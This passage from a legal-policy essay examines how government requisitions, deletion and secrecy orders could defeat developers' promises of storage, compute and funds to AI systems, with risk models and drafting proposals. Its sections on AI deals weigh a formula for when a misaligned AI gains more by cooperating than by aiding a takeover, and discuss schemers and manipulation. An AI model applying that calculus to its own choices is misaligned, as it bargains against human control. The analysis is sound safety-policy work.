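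Vinson reasoned that the Army had "destroyed, not appropriated" the terminals. He compared them to bridges that retreating Union soldiers burned in the Civil War, and to houses that a city pulls down to stop a fire. In a footnote, he cited the Lord Mayor of London, who in 1666 refused to have forty wooden houses demolished because he feared being liable for trespass, and half the city burned. Vinson thought the Army's use of the word "requisitioned" made no difference, since in practice it was telling the companies to leave.

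Douglas answered that the Army had used the terminals to help win the war as surely as if it had requisitioned food, so the public should pay. His argument has force, especially since the government paid for fuel it had burned for the same reason. The majority's best reply is that the Japanese were about to capture the terminals. Vinson wrote that the companies would certainly have had no claim if the Army had destroyed the terminals after retreating.

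That reply works for a data centre on an island that an enemy is about to capture. If American soldiers blew up the disks, the developer could expect no compensation. It works much less well for theft over a network. Hackers who copy a file leave the original behind, so deleting M to keep it from them would deprive the developer of something it would otherwise have kept. Disconnecting the building from the network would usually protect M just as well.

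If officials instead deleted M because they thought the model itself was dangerous, the fire cases would fit better than the war cases. So would a 1909 decision, which Vinson also cited, that denied payment to the owners of a factory in Cuba. American soldiers had destroyed the factory because they believed it harboured a contagious disease. Even Douglas might not have sided with the developer, because he stressed that the Manila terminals were not a public nuisance. The developer would have to show that M was harmless, or that switching it off would have been enough.

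The result changes again if the government copies M before making the developer delete it. The government would then have appropriated the model for later use, and Vinson's main reason for refusing payment would no longer apply.

*Caltex* also leaves open whether the government may order the deletion at all, which is the question that matters most for M, because the oil companies conceded that the Army had the right to destroy their terminals and argued only about money. A general's power to destroy property in a city under attack doesn't imply that an official in Washington may order a company in Texas to erase a file. The steel seizure case suggests that the official would need a statute.

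### Orders the developer may not disclose

A developer that can't keep a promise because of an order would want to explain why. After the June directive, Anthropic could do so immediately, and Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) carried its statement the same day.

Other government demands come with a ban on talking about them. The FBI can use a national security letter to demand certain customer records from telephone and internet companies. If the FBI certifies that disclosure could cause harm, the company may tell only its lawyer, the people it needs in order to comply, and anyone else the FBI approves. A federal appeals court upheld these rules in 2017, partly because a company can ask a judge to review the ban. The FBI can't use these letters to obtain model weights, but Congress could put similar secrecy rules in a new AI law.

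Read literally, a ban on telling any person would not stop a developer from telling M, because M is not a person. The developer would be unwise to rely on that reading, since staff might later read the conversation or M might repeat the news to someone else. If the order is classified, the rules also forbid putting classified information on a computer the government has not approved, so typing the explanation into M's prompt on an ordinary server would be a breach even if nobody read it.

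A secrecy order would create a conflict for Anthropic, whose constitution for Claude includes an undertaking to "tell Claude the things it needs to know about its situation". Such an order normally requires a developer to stay silent but not to lie, so the developer could decline to answer a question without deceiving the model. But if M starts running in November 2035 instead of October, asks what happened and gets no answer, it can't tell whether a lawful order caused the delay or the developer rented out the machines for more money.

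The trustee could not contest a secret order it had never heard of. Secrecy would have no effect on M in most years, because a stored model receives no information until somebody runs it. A copy of M on a government network would have only the information officials chose to give it.

### Who could object, and who would be paid

Courts have settled a good deal about owners and customers, and almost nothing about AI systems.

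| Party | Can it challenge an order? | Can it claim money? | How settled is the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, for its weights and chips | Yes for a taking; probably not for a ban on use | Decided for steel mills and trade secrets; inferred for weights |
| Cloud provider | Yes, for an order addressed to it | The price of a rated order | Mostly set by statute and regulation |
| Trustee | Yes, for the fund | Usually not for a freeze | Courts have heard challenges from charities whose assets were frozen |
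| Customer with a contract | Perhaps | Probably not, if the order only ends the contract | Decided on payment in *Omnia*; no ruling on access to a model |
| M | No | No | Inferred from its lack of legal personality |

Legion, the legal software company that sued over the June directive, did so as a customer. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) quotes its claim to a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. That resembles Omnia's claim to its steel, but Legion asked the court to set the order aside, as NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports, so it didn't have to show that the government had taken its contract. Legion could also point to its own injury, because its developers in Canada had lost access. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's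 *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

Anthropic took no part in the case, which ended before any ruling. The suit shows that a customer can bring a complaint before a judge when the developer prefers to negotiate, but it does not show that the customer would win.

M could not file a lawsuit. The closest decided cases concern animals. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), a federal appeals court considered a copyright claim brought on behalf of a monkey that had taken photographs of itself. The court reluctantly accepted that the Constitution did not rule out a suit by an animal, but held that the Copyright Act did not authorise one. By the same reasoning, M's supporters would need Congress to give AI systems a right to sue.

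Even with that right, M would have a weak claim to most of what it had lost. Its month of computing is a promise of future service, much like Omnia's steel, so M would lose it to a rated order without payment. M's claim to the stored copy is also weak, because the developer owns the file. M's best claim would be to the fund, because the developer has already given up that money and the beneficiary of an ordinary trust has a property interest in what the trustee holds. A human in M's place would be in a position more like that of International Paper, which owned its share of the canal, than that of Omnia. But until the law lets an AI system hold such an interest, only the trustee can go to court over the money.

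## How override risk changes what a promise is worth, and what a developer can do beforehand

A promise to pay M next month and a promise to store its weights until 2050 are subject to the same laws, but the longer promise gives a government far more time to invoke those laws. A simple model shows how quickly the risk adds up.

Let q be the probability that the developer keeps its promise if nobody stops it, and h the chance in any one year of an override that permanently prevents it from doing so. A promise due in T years can be kept only if no such override happens in any of those years, so the probability that it is kept is q(1 − h)^T. The table assumes a perfectly reliable developer (q = 1).

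| Promise due in | Chance of success if h is 1 per cent | Chance of success if h is 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99 per cent | 97 per cent |
| 9 years, about when M is due to run | 91 per cent | 76 per cent |
| 25 years, about as long as the storage promise | 78 per cent | 47 per cent |

Both rates are illustrative, because there is no record of past promises to AI systems to estimate them from. If the developer is less reliable, every figure falls in proportion. With q at 80 per cent, the 78 per cent in the bottom row becomes 62 per cent.

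The formula suits the stored copy best, because an order to delete M could come in any year and nobody could reverse the deletion. For the running time, h should exclude a ban that begins in 2029 and ends in 2031, because the developer could still run M in 2035.

### If the crises come together

The model's weakest assumption is that the risk is the same every year. Governments use emergency powers in crises, and powerful AI could itself cause one, through a cyberattack, an accident or a race with a rival state. The risk may therefore be highest around the time powerful AI arrives.

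Suppose a developer makes its promise at the end of 2026, and the yearly risk of an override is 1 per cent except during a crisis from 2030 to 2034, when it is 15 per cent. The promise has a 97 per cent chance of surviving to the end of 2029, 43 per cent to the end of 2034, and 37 per cent to the end of 2050. A payment due just before the crisis is more than twice as likely to arrive as one due just after it, while waiting another 16 years lowers the chance by only about 6 percentage points.

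This is a problem for Redwood Research's plan, which keeps most of the money in escrow until civilisation has stabilised. The fund would have to survive the years in which a government is most likely to seize or freeze it. Paying before those years would make the promise more credible, but there is a good safety reason to wait. Raemon, a commenter on *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, thought nobody should pay until people can reliably detect AI systems that are trying to cause a catastrophe, because too much could go wrong with a payment in, say, 2029. Nardo largely agreed, but was happy to make small, harmless payments early to set a precedent, such as a $100 donation to a malaria charity.

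### What writers on AI deals say about governments

Most proposals for deals mention the state only in passing. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, an informal paper, proposes giving cooperative AI systems a huge reward once humans have solved alignment and can easily check each system's record. It describes as somewhat reassuring that many of the people who made the promise would probably still be alive to keep it. According to a footnote, they might be unable to keep it if some faction of humans had taken over. A lawful requisition, though much less dramatic than a takeover, could stop the payment just as effectively.

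*Law-Following AI 3* raises the problem that AI systems that simply do what their users want would have incentives to break the law. That makes it harder to believe any commitment about what people or states will do once they have AGI, meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work. The problem would also affect a government's own promises, so on this reasoning M should not put much weight on a law that protects its fund today.

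Other writers object to the deals themselves. Stephen Fowler, the commenter who doubted that any major government would accept such deals, also warned that they widen the "attack surface" through which an intelligent system could manipulate society. He feared that individual researchers would start negotiating on their own. A related objection is that a private company has no authority to bargain with a dangerous system on its country's behalf.

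An official who accepted these objections would see an override as correcting a mistake, which is a reason to set h higher for M's assets than for ordinary property. People also defend each other's property partly because theirs might be next, but few would see a seizure of M's assets as a threat to their own.

Legal rights for AI systems would help only a little. They would let M sue for compensation if the government took its fund, but the government could still take it. According to Transformer, the law professor Peter Salib wants AI systems to be able to own property and make contracts, while Alexa Pan of Redwood Research thinks such rights would make deals easier to enforce but are not essential.

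### Can a better offer make up for the risk?

On a pessimistic view, override risk makes distant promises worthless. If the risk is 3 per cent a year, M will more likely than not lose a 25-year promise, and the developer can't bind the government of 2050. Some researchers already prefer deals that both sides can complete and check in the near term, and override risk strengthens their case.

The opposing view is that override risk is one more reason for M to discount the developer's promise. M already has to allow for the chance that the developer is lying, goes bankrupt or wrongly decides that M broke the deal. Redwood Research points out that a higher payoff can compensate for weak credibility.

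A formula in *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* makes it possible to test this. An AI system does better by cooperating if

U(C) × p(W) > [U(T) − U(C)] × p(D)

U(C) is the value to the system of the compensation, and U(T) is the value to it of an AI takeover. p(W) is the chance that humans win even if the system works against them, and p(D) is the chance that its defection makes them lose. The formula assumes that humans compensate the system if they win. If the compensation arrives only with probability s, s × U(C) replaces U(C).

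Suppose a takeover is worth 100 to an AI, M, and humans have an 80 per cent chance of winning if M defects and an 82 per cent chance if it cooperates. M should then cooperate if the payment it can expect when humans win is worth more than about 2.4. A promised payment of 4 has an expected value of 3.1 if it has a 78 per cent chance of arriving, which is enough, but only 1.9 if the chance is 47 per cent. In the second case, the developer could restore M's incentive to cooperate by raising the payment to 5.3.

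So the discount view is right about the arithmetic, at least for money, but the extra cost depends heavily on how M values money. If M values it in proportion to the amount, the developer can make up for a fall in the chance of payment from 78 to 47 per cent by raising the fund from 10 million dollars to about 17 million. If the value grows only with the square root of the amount, the fund has to reach about 28 million. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends training systems to value resources with roughly this kind of diminishing return, but the same training would make it expensive to offset a low chance of payment with a larger sum.

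There is also a limit to how much a developer can usefully offer. Redwood Research notes that an implausibly high offer can reduce credibility, and a larger fund would be a more tempting target for a government. Money cannot restore the last copy of M's weights, so a developer that promises to store them has to reduce the risk of an override.

However, state power doesn't always make a deal less attractive. If officials guarded the developer's laboratories so well that humans would lose only 1 percentage point from M's defection, the payment worth 4 would be enough even at 47 per cent.

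### Paying early

Keeping a promise early protects it from every kind of order, but only for the part the developer has already delivered. Once M's trustee has spent money on a hospital, a freeze on the fund can't stop that payment. Similarly, a rated order in 2035 can't take back a month of running time that M had in 2027. Money the trustee still holds remains exposed, however, and a promise to store a file until 2050 can't be kept early.

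Suppose M could spend half the fund after one year and the rest after 25, with h at 3 per cent. M would then spend 7.2 million dollars on average, compared with 4.7 million if it had to wait 25 years for the whole fund. The chance of getting nothing would fall from 53 per cent to 3 per cent, which would matter a great deal to a risk-averse system.

The drawback is that the developer gives the reward before it knows whether M cooperated. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs* partly avoids this by dividing the reward. A system that admitted it was misaligned would get something almost immediately, in a harmless form such as computing time in a secure environment or spending on a cause it cares about. The reward for not helping a takeover would come much later, when people could check. Redwood Research also favours rewarding an AI system immediately where it can show better behaviour immediately,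 since this builds a record of kept promises. That record would give M reason to raise its estimate of q for whatever the developer still owes.

### Several custodians

Suppose three American storage companies each hold a copy of M, and each copy faces a separate 3 per cent yearly risk. The chance that at least one survives 25 years is 85 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for a single copy.

The risks are unlikely to be independent, though. If 2 percentage points of the yearly risk come from national orders that reach all three companies, and only 1 point from events at a single site, the chance is about 60 per cent. Adding more American custodians would barely improve it. Having several custodians therefore protects M against the seizure of one building or the blocking of one trustee's account, but not against an order to delete every copy or a freeze on the whole fund.

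Extra copies also give thieves more opportunities. If each site has a 1 per cent yearly chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft in 25 years rises from 22 per cent with one site to 53 per cent with three. The developer could encrypt the copies and split the key among five people, so that any three could restore it. A thief would then need the key as well as the file. But the model would be lost if three keyholders lost their parts, and a government with authority over three of them could force them to decrypt the model.

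When the promise is to pay money, the main cost comes at the start. A commenter on *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* suggested using an escrow agent but acknowledged that the payer would have to put up the money right away, which might discourage it from making the promise at all.

### Copies abroad

*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* favours having trusted people in several countries, and Redwood Research suggests that the United States may not be the ideal place for its foundation. Storing M abroad would protect it from an American seizure of American disks, but not from the host country's emergency laws or from an order to an American developer that could still delete the foreign copy.

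American export rules generally don't treat storing a properly encrypted, unclassified file abroad as an export, except in certain countries, so a developer can keep an encrypted copy abroad fairly easily. But that copy is of little use if an American order stops the developer from opening it. A foreign custodian therefore needs both the file and the key, preferably before any export order arrives, though giving the custodian the key could require a licence.

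That independence has a serious drawback. If M turned out to be dangerous, neither the developer nor an American court could be sure of getting the copy back. A foreign copy makes the most sense for a model the developer would be willing to publish, and the least for one suspected of scheming. A foreign trustee can also give the fund the foreign interest that IEEPA requires.

### Stating the exception in the promise

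If a promise makes an exception for government orders, a developer that obeys one hasn't broken its word, though the exception can't stop the order. The exception therefore gives M better grounds for judging q. A developer that promises to store weights "whatever happens" is either naive or prepared to break the law, and M has reason to distrust it either way.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) is a sample policy for an imaginary company, MAGMA. It recommends that a real policy say how firmly the company holds each commitment and how the company could change it. MAGMA promises to save the weights of every deployed system unless the models ask otherwise, but says only that it intends to compensate for harm "if able to do so". That wording would excuse MAGMA if a government order prevented payment, but also if the company were short of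 cash.

A better clause would excuse the developer only for what a binding order requires, and only while the order lasts. It could also specify a substitute, so that if rated orders took every suitable accelerator throughout 2035, the developer would run M as soon as it lawfully could and add to the fund whatever the government had paid for M's machines. This would lower h, because some orders would delay the promise instead of defeating it, but it would not help if officials had deleted the last copy.

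A developer that regretted its promise might invite officials to forbid it from keeping that promise, so any exception for government orders should exclude orders that the developer asked for. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes a wider safeguard, in which developers would keep weights and records and later compensate AI systems for harm they suffered as a result of helping. This could make up for some overrides, but a later government could block the compensation too.

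### Contesting orders and giving notice

A duty to contest is most useful against an order with a doubtful legal basis, such as a demand for unrestricted ownership of M's weights under the Defense Production Act. It is of little use against a properly issued rated order. Lawsuits are expensive, they can damage relations with a regulator or a large customer, and the developer may lose.

The greater danger is that the government may be right to want M switched off, since these deals are meant largely for systems that developers suspect of misalignment. A developer that had promised to fight every order would then have to protect a harmful system when delay could do the most damage.

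*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further and rejects such deals because AI systems probably wouldn't value keeping a promise for its own sake. Its example is an AI that humans let become a superintelligence in exchange for a share of the universe's resources. M's deal is much more modest, since M has already done its part and would get money, storage and one month of running time. But officials may have no way to confirm that M behaved well, and the objection is a serious reason not to let it run.

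The duty should therefore depend on whether the developer could undo the order's effects. The developer should immediately obey an order to stop running M and challenge it afterwards, because it can restart the model if it wins. If ordered to delete the weights or hand them over, it should seek an emergency ruling before the deadline. It could also offer to seal the weights under official supervision. Sealing them would deal with most of the danger from running M, though some risk of theft would remain.

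Giving notice of an order is easier than fighting it. The developer could tell the trustee and the public about the order, then tell M the next time it runs. Forethought proposes markers called honesty tags, between which a company promises not to lie to its models. An explanation inside those tags would help M tell a real order from an excuse.

Secret orders are harder to handle. Forethought's draft already requires a public compliance report every quarter. The developer could state in each report that no government order has affected its promises, and drop the statement if it stopped being true. Internet companies have published similar statements, known as warrant canaries, but it is unclear whether dropping one would violate a secrecy order.

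### Agreeing terms with the government first

A developer could ask the government to agree in advance to leave M's stored copy alone, or to exempt 1,000 accelerators from rated orders for a month. The exemption would be a small request of a government that might want tens of thousands of accelerators. An agreement would protect M against the agency that signed it, if that agency had the authority to sign and kept its word. It would not stop another agency from acting under a different statute or Congress from changing the law.

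Courts might award money if the government broke such an agreement. The silk buyer in *Horowitz* got nothing after a general embargo. But in *United States v. Winstar* (1996), regulators had promised favourable accounting treatment to savings institutions that took over failing ones, and the Supreme Court held the government liable after Congress withdrew it. A carefully drafted agreement could likewise put the financial risk of a new law on the government, but the agreement would still be unlikely to get M's accelerators back in time.

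To negotiate with officials, the developer would have to disclose its deal with M, and they might forbid the deal or demand something in return. If Fowler is right that no major government would tolerate these deals, the developer should find that out before M relies on one. Officials might also know of a danger that the developer had missed.

Preservation is probably the easiest term to agree on, since the proposed AI Kill Switch Act already includes it. Congress could go further and require officials to consider sealed storage before ordering any deletion. The copy of M would then be safer from a hasty deletion order, and the government could still keep M switched off.
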